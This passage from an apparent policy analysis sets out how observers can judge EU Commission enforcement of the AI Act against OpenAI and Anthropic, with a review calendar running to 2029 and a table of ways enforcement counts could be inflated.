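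Ordinary reasons for a delay include new documents from the company or a change in the suspected breach. A reason is more convincing if the Commission can say when it arose. For example, if the Commission received 5,000 pages of test records on 10 January 2027, a decision in March would be unsurprising.

The dispute over whether the Act covers models under test is also a possible reason, because the Commission may doubt it would win in court. But in October 2026 a Commission official said the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The official also said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the Commission later closed the inquiries because the Act does not cover testing, it should explain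 why it changed its mind. New legal advice or a court ruling would be a good explanation.

The most persuasive evidence of political pressure would be different treatment of similar cases. Suppose the Commission prepared proceedings against an American and a European developer over comparable security failures. If it opened the European case on schedule but shelved the American one after a tariff threat, without giving a reason, pressure would be the most likely explanation. With only one case, an observer should record "delayed, no reason given" and not infer a cause.

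A lack of capacity can also look like political pressure. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness were slowing the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money were hampering enforcement. If cases against companies of every nationality are equally slow, staffing is the better explanation.

Pressure can also make a regulator act too soon. A case opened mainly to satisfy the Commission's critics would probably narrow later, so an observer should compare the suspicions the Commission announces at the start with those that remain in its preliminary findings.

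### The review calendar

| Date | What happens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The Commission may open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic | The official announcement, the suspected breach and the legal basis |
| Early March 2027 | The AI Board holds its next meeting | Whether governments report new appointments |
| 11 April 2027 | Replies that the Commission was reviewing in October are six months old | How many have led to a further step, a correction or a closure |
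| 24 May 2027 | Six months since the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether either case has moved or ended |
| 2 June 2027 | Six months before the Annex III duties | Guidelines, standards, national authorities and any proposal for further delay |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for older GPAI models become enforceable | Evaluations, training summaries and the first full year of complaints |
| 2 December 2027 | The Annex III duties start | Which national authorities can enforce them |
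| 2 August 2028 | The Annex I duties start; Commission reports on supervision and the AI Office are due | Official figures against the observer's own log |
| 2 August 2029 | The Commission's report on the whole Act is due | Fines, orders and commitments after three years |

The decision expected around the turn of the year matters because it would open the first formal case under the Act's rules for models. It should not change how any other row is read, because opening proceedings would show that the Commission is willing to investigate two companies, but not whether Estonia enforces the rules on hiring tools, for example.

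Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 lose their transitional relief in August 2027. Until then, a company can have one model that is subject to enforcement and another that is not, so observers should record each model's release date. The AI Office may send a wave of RFIs about older models in autumn 2027. The count would then rise because more models are covered, so observers should compare RFIs per covered model before concluding that enforcement has become stricter.

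The exemption for systems already on the market gives companies an incentive to release products before the Annex III duties start in December 2027. A cluster of launches that October and November would suggest that companies are using the exemption. Because investigations take time, observers should wait until December 2028 to judge the first year of national enforcement of these duties.

The Commission's reports in 2028 and 2029 will contain figures that outsiders cannot collect. If the Commission's totals differ from those in an independent log, different definitions are the first explanation to check.

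An unexpected event can justify an earlier review. If a court ruled in March 2027 that the Act does not cover models under test, there would be no reason to wait until May to reassess the OpenAI and Anthropic row.

### How the counts can be gamed

Once people judge a regulator by a count, the regulator has a reason to raise the count in the easiest way. This need not be dishonest, since an official whose superiors want more RFIs may sincerely believe that three short letters are clearer than one long one.

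Some formal actions can take far more staff time than others. If one lawyer can draft ten routine letters in a week, and a model evaluation takes four people three months, the office could send more than 500 letters with the staff time needed for one evaluation. An index that gave each formal action one point would therefore favour sending letters over evaluating models.

The best protection is to pair each count with a second figure that exposes cheap increases.

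| Count | Cheap way to raise it | Second figure to check |
|---|---|---|
| RFIs | Split one inquiry into several letters | Share of cases with an outcome |
| Safety unit staff | Transfer administrators or count trainees | Share of staff with technical backgrounds |
| Guidance delivered on time | Publish a vague text by the deadline | Number of disputed questions it answers |
| National authorities | Name a ministry that cannot investigate | States whose authority can impose fines |
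| Infringement cases | Send first letters and stop | Cases that reach a reasoned opinion |
| Code signatories | Soften a difficult commitment | Changes between the old and new texts |
| Training summaries | Fill in the form with generalities | Independent grades for quality |

Because the test dates are public, the Commission could also be tempted to send OpenAI another letter on 23 May 2027, the day before the test, and claim progress. The threshold therefore requires an evaluation or proceedings, not just another RFI. Researchers can also select ten training summaries at random each quarter, so that a company cannot know in advance which of its models to document carefully.

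Observers can manipulate the thresholds too. A campaign group might choose a test that the Commission is almost certain to fail, and an industry association might choose one that the Commission has already passed. Each threshold should therefore have a published reason and a date, and any revision should apply only to tests whose results are still unknown.
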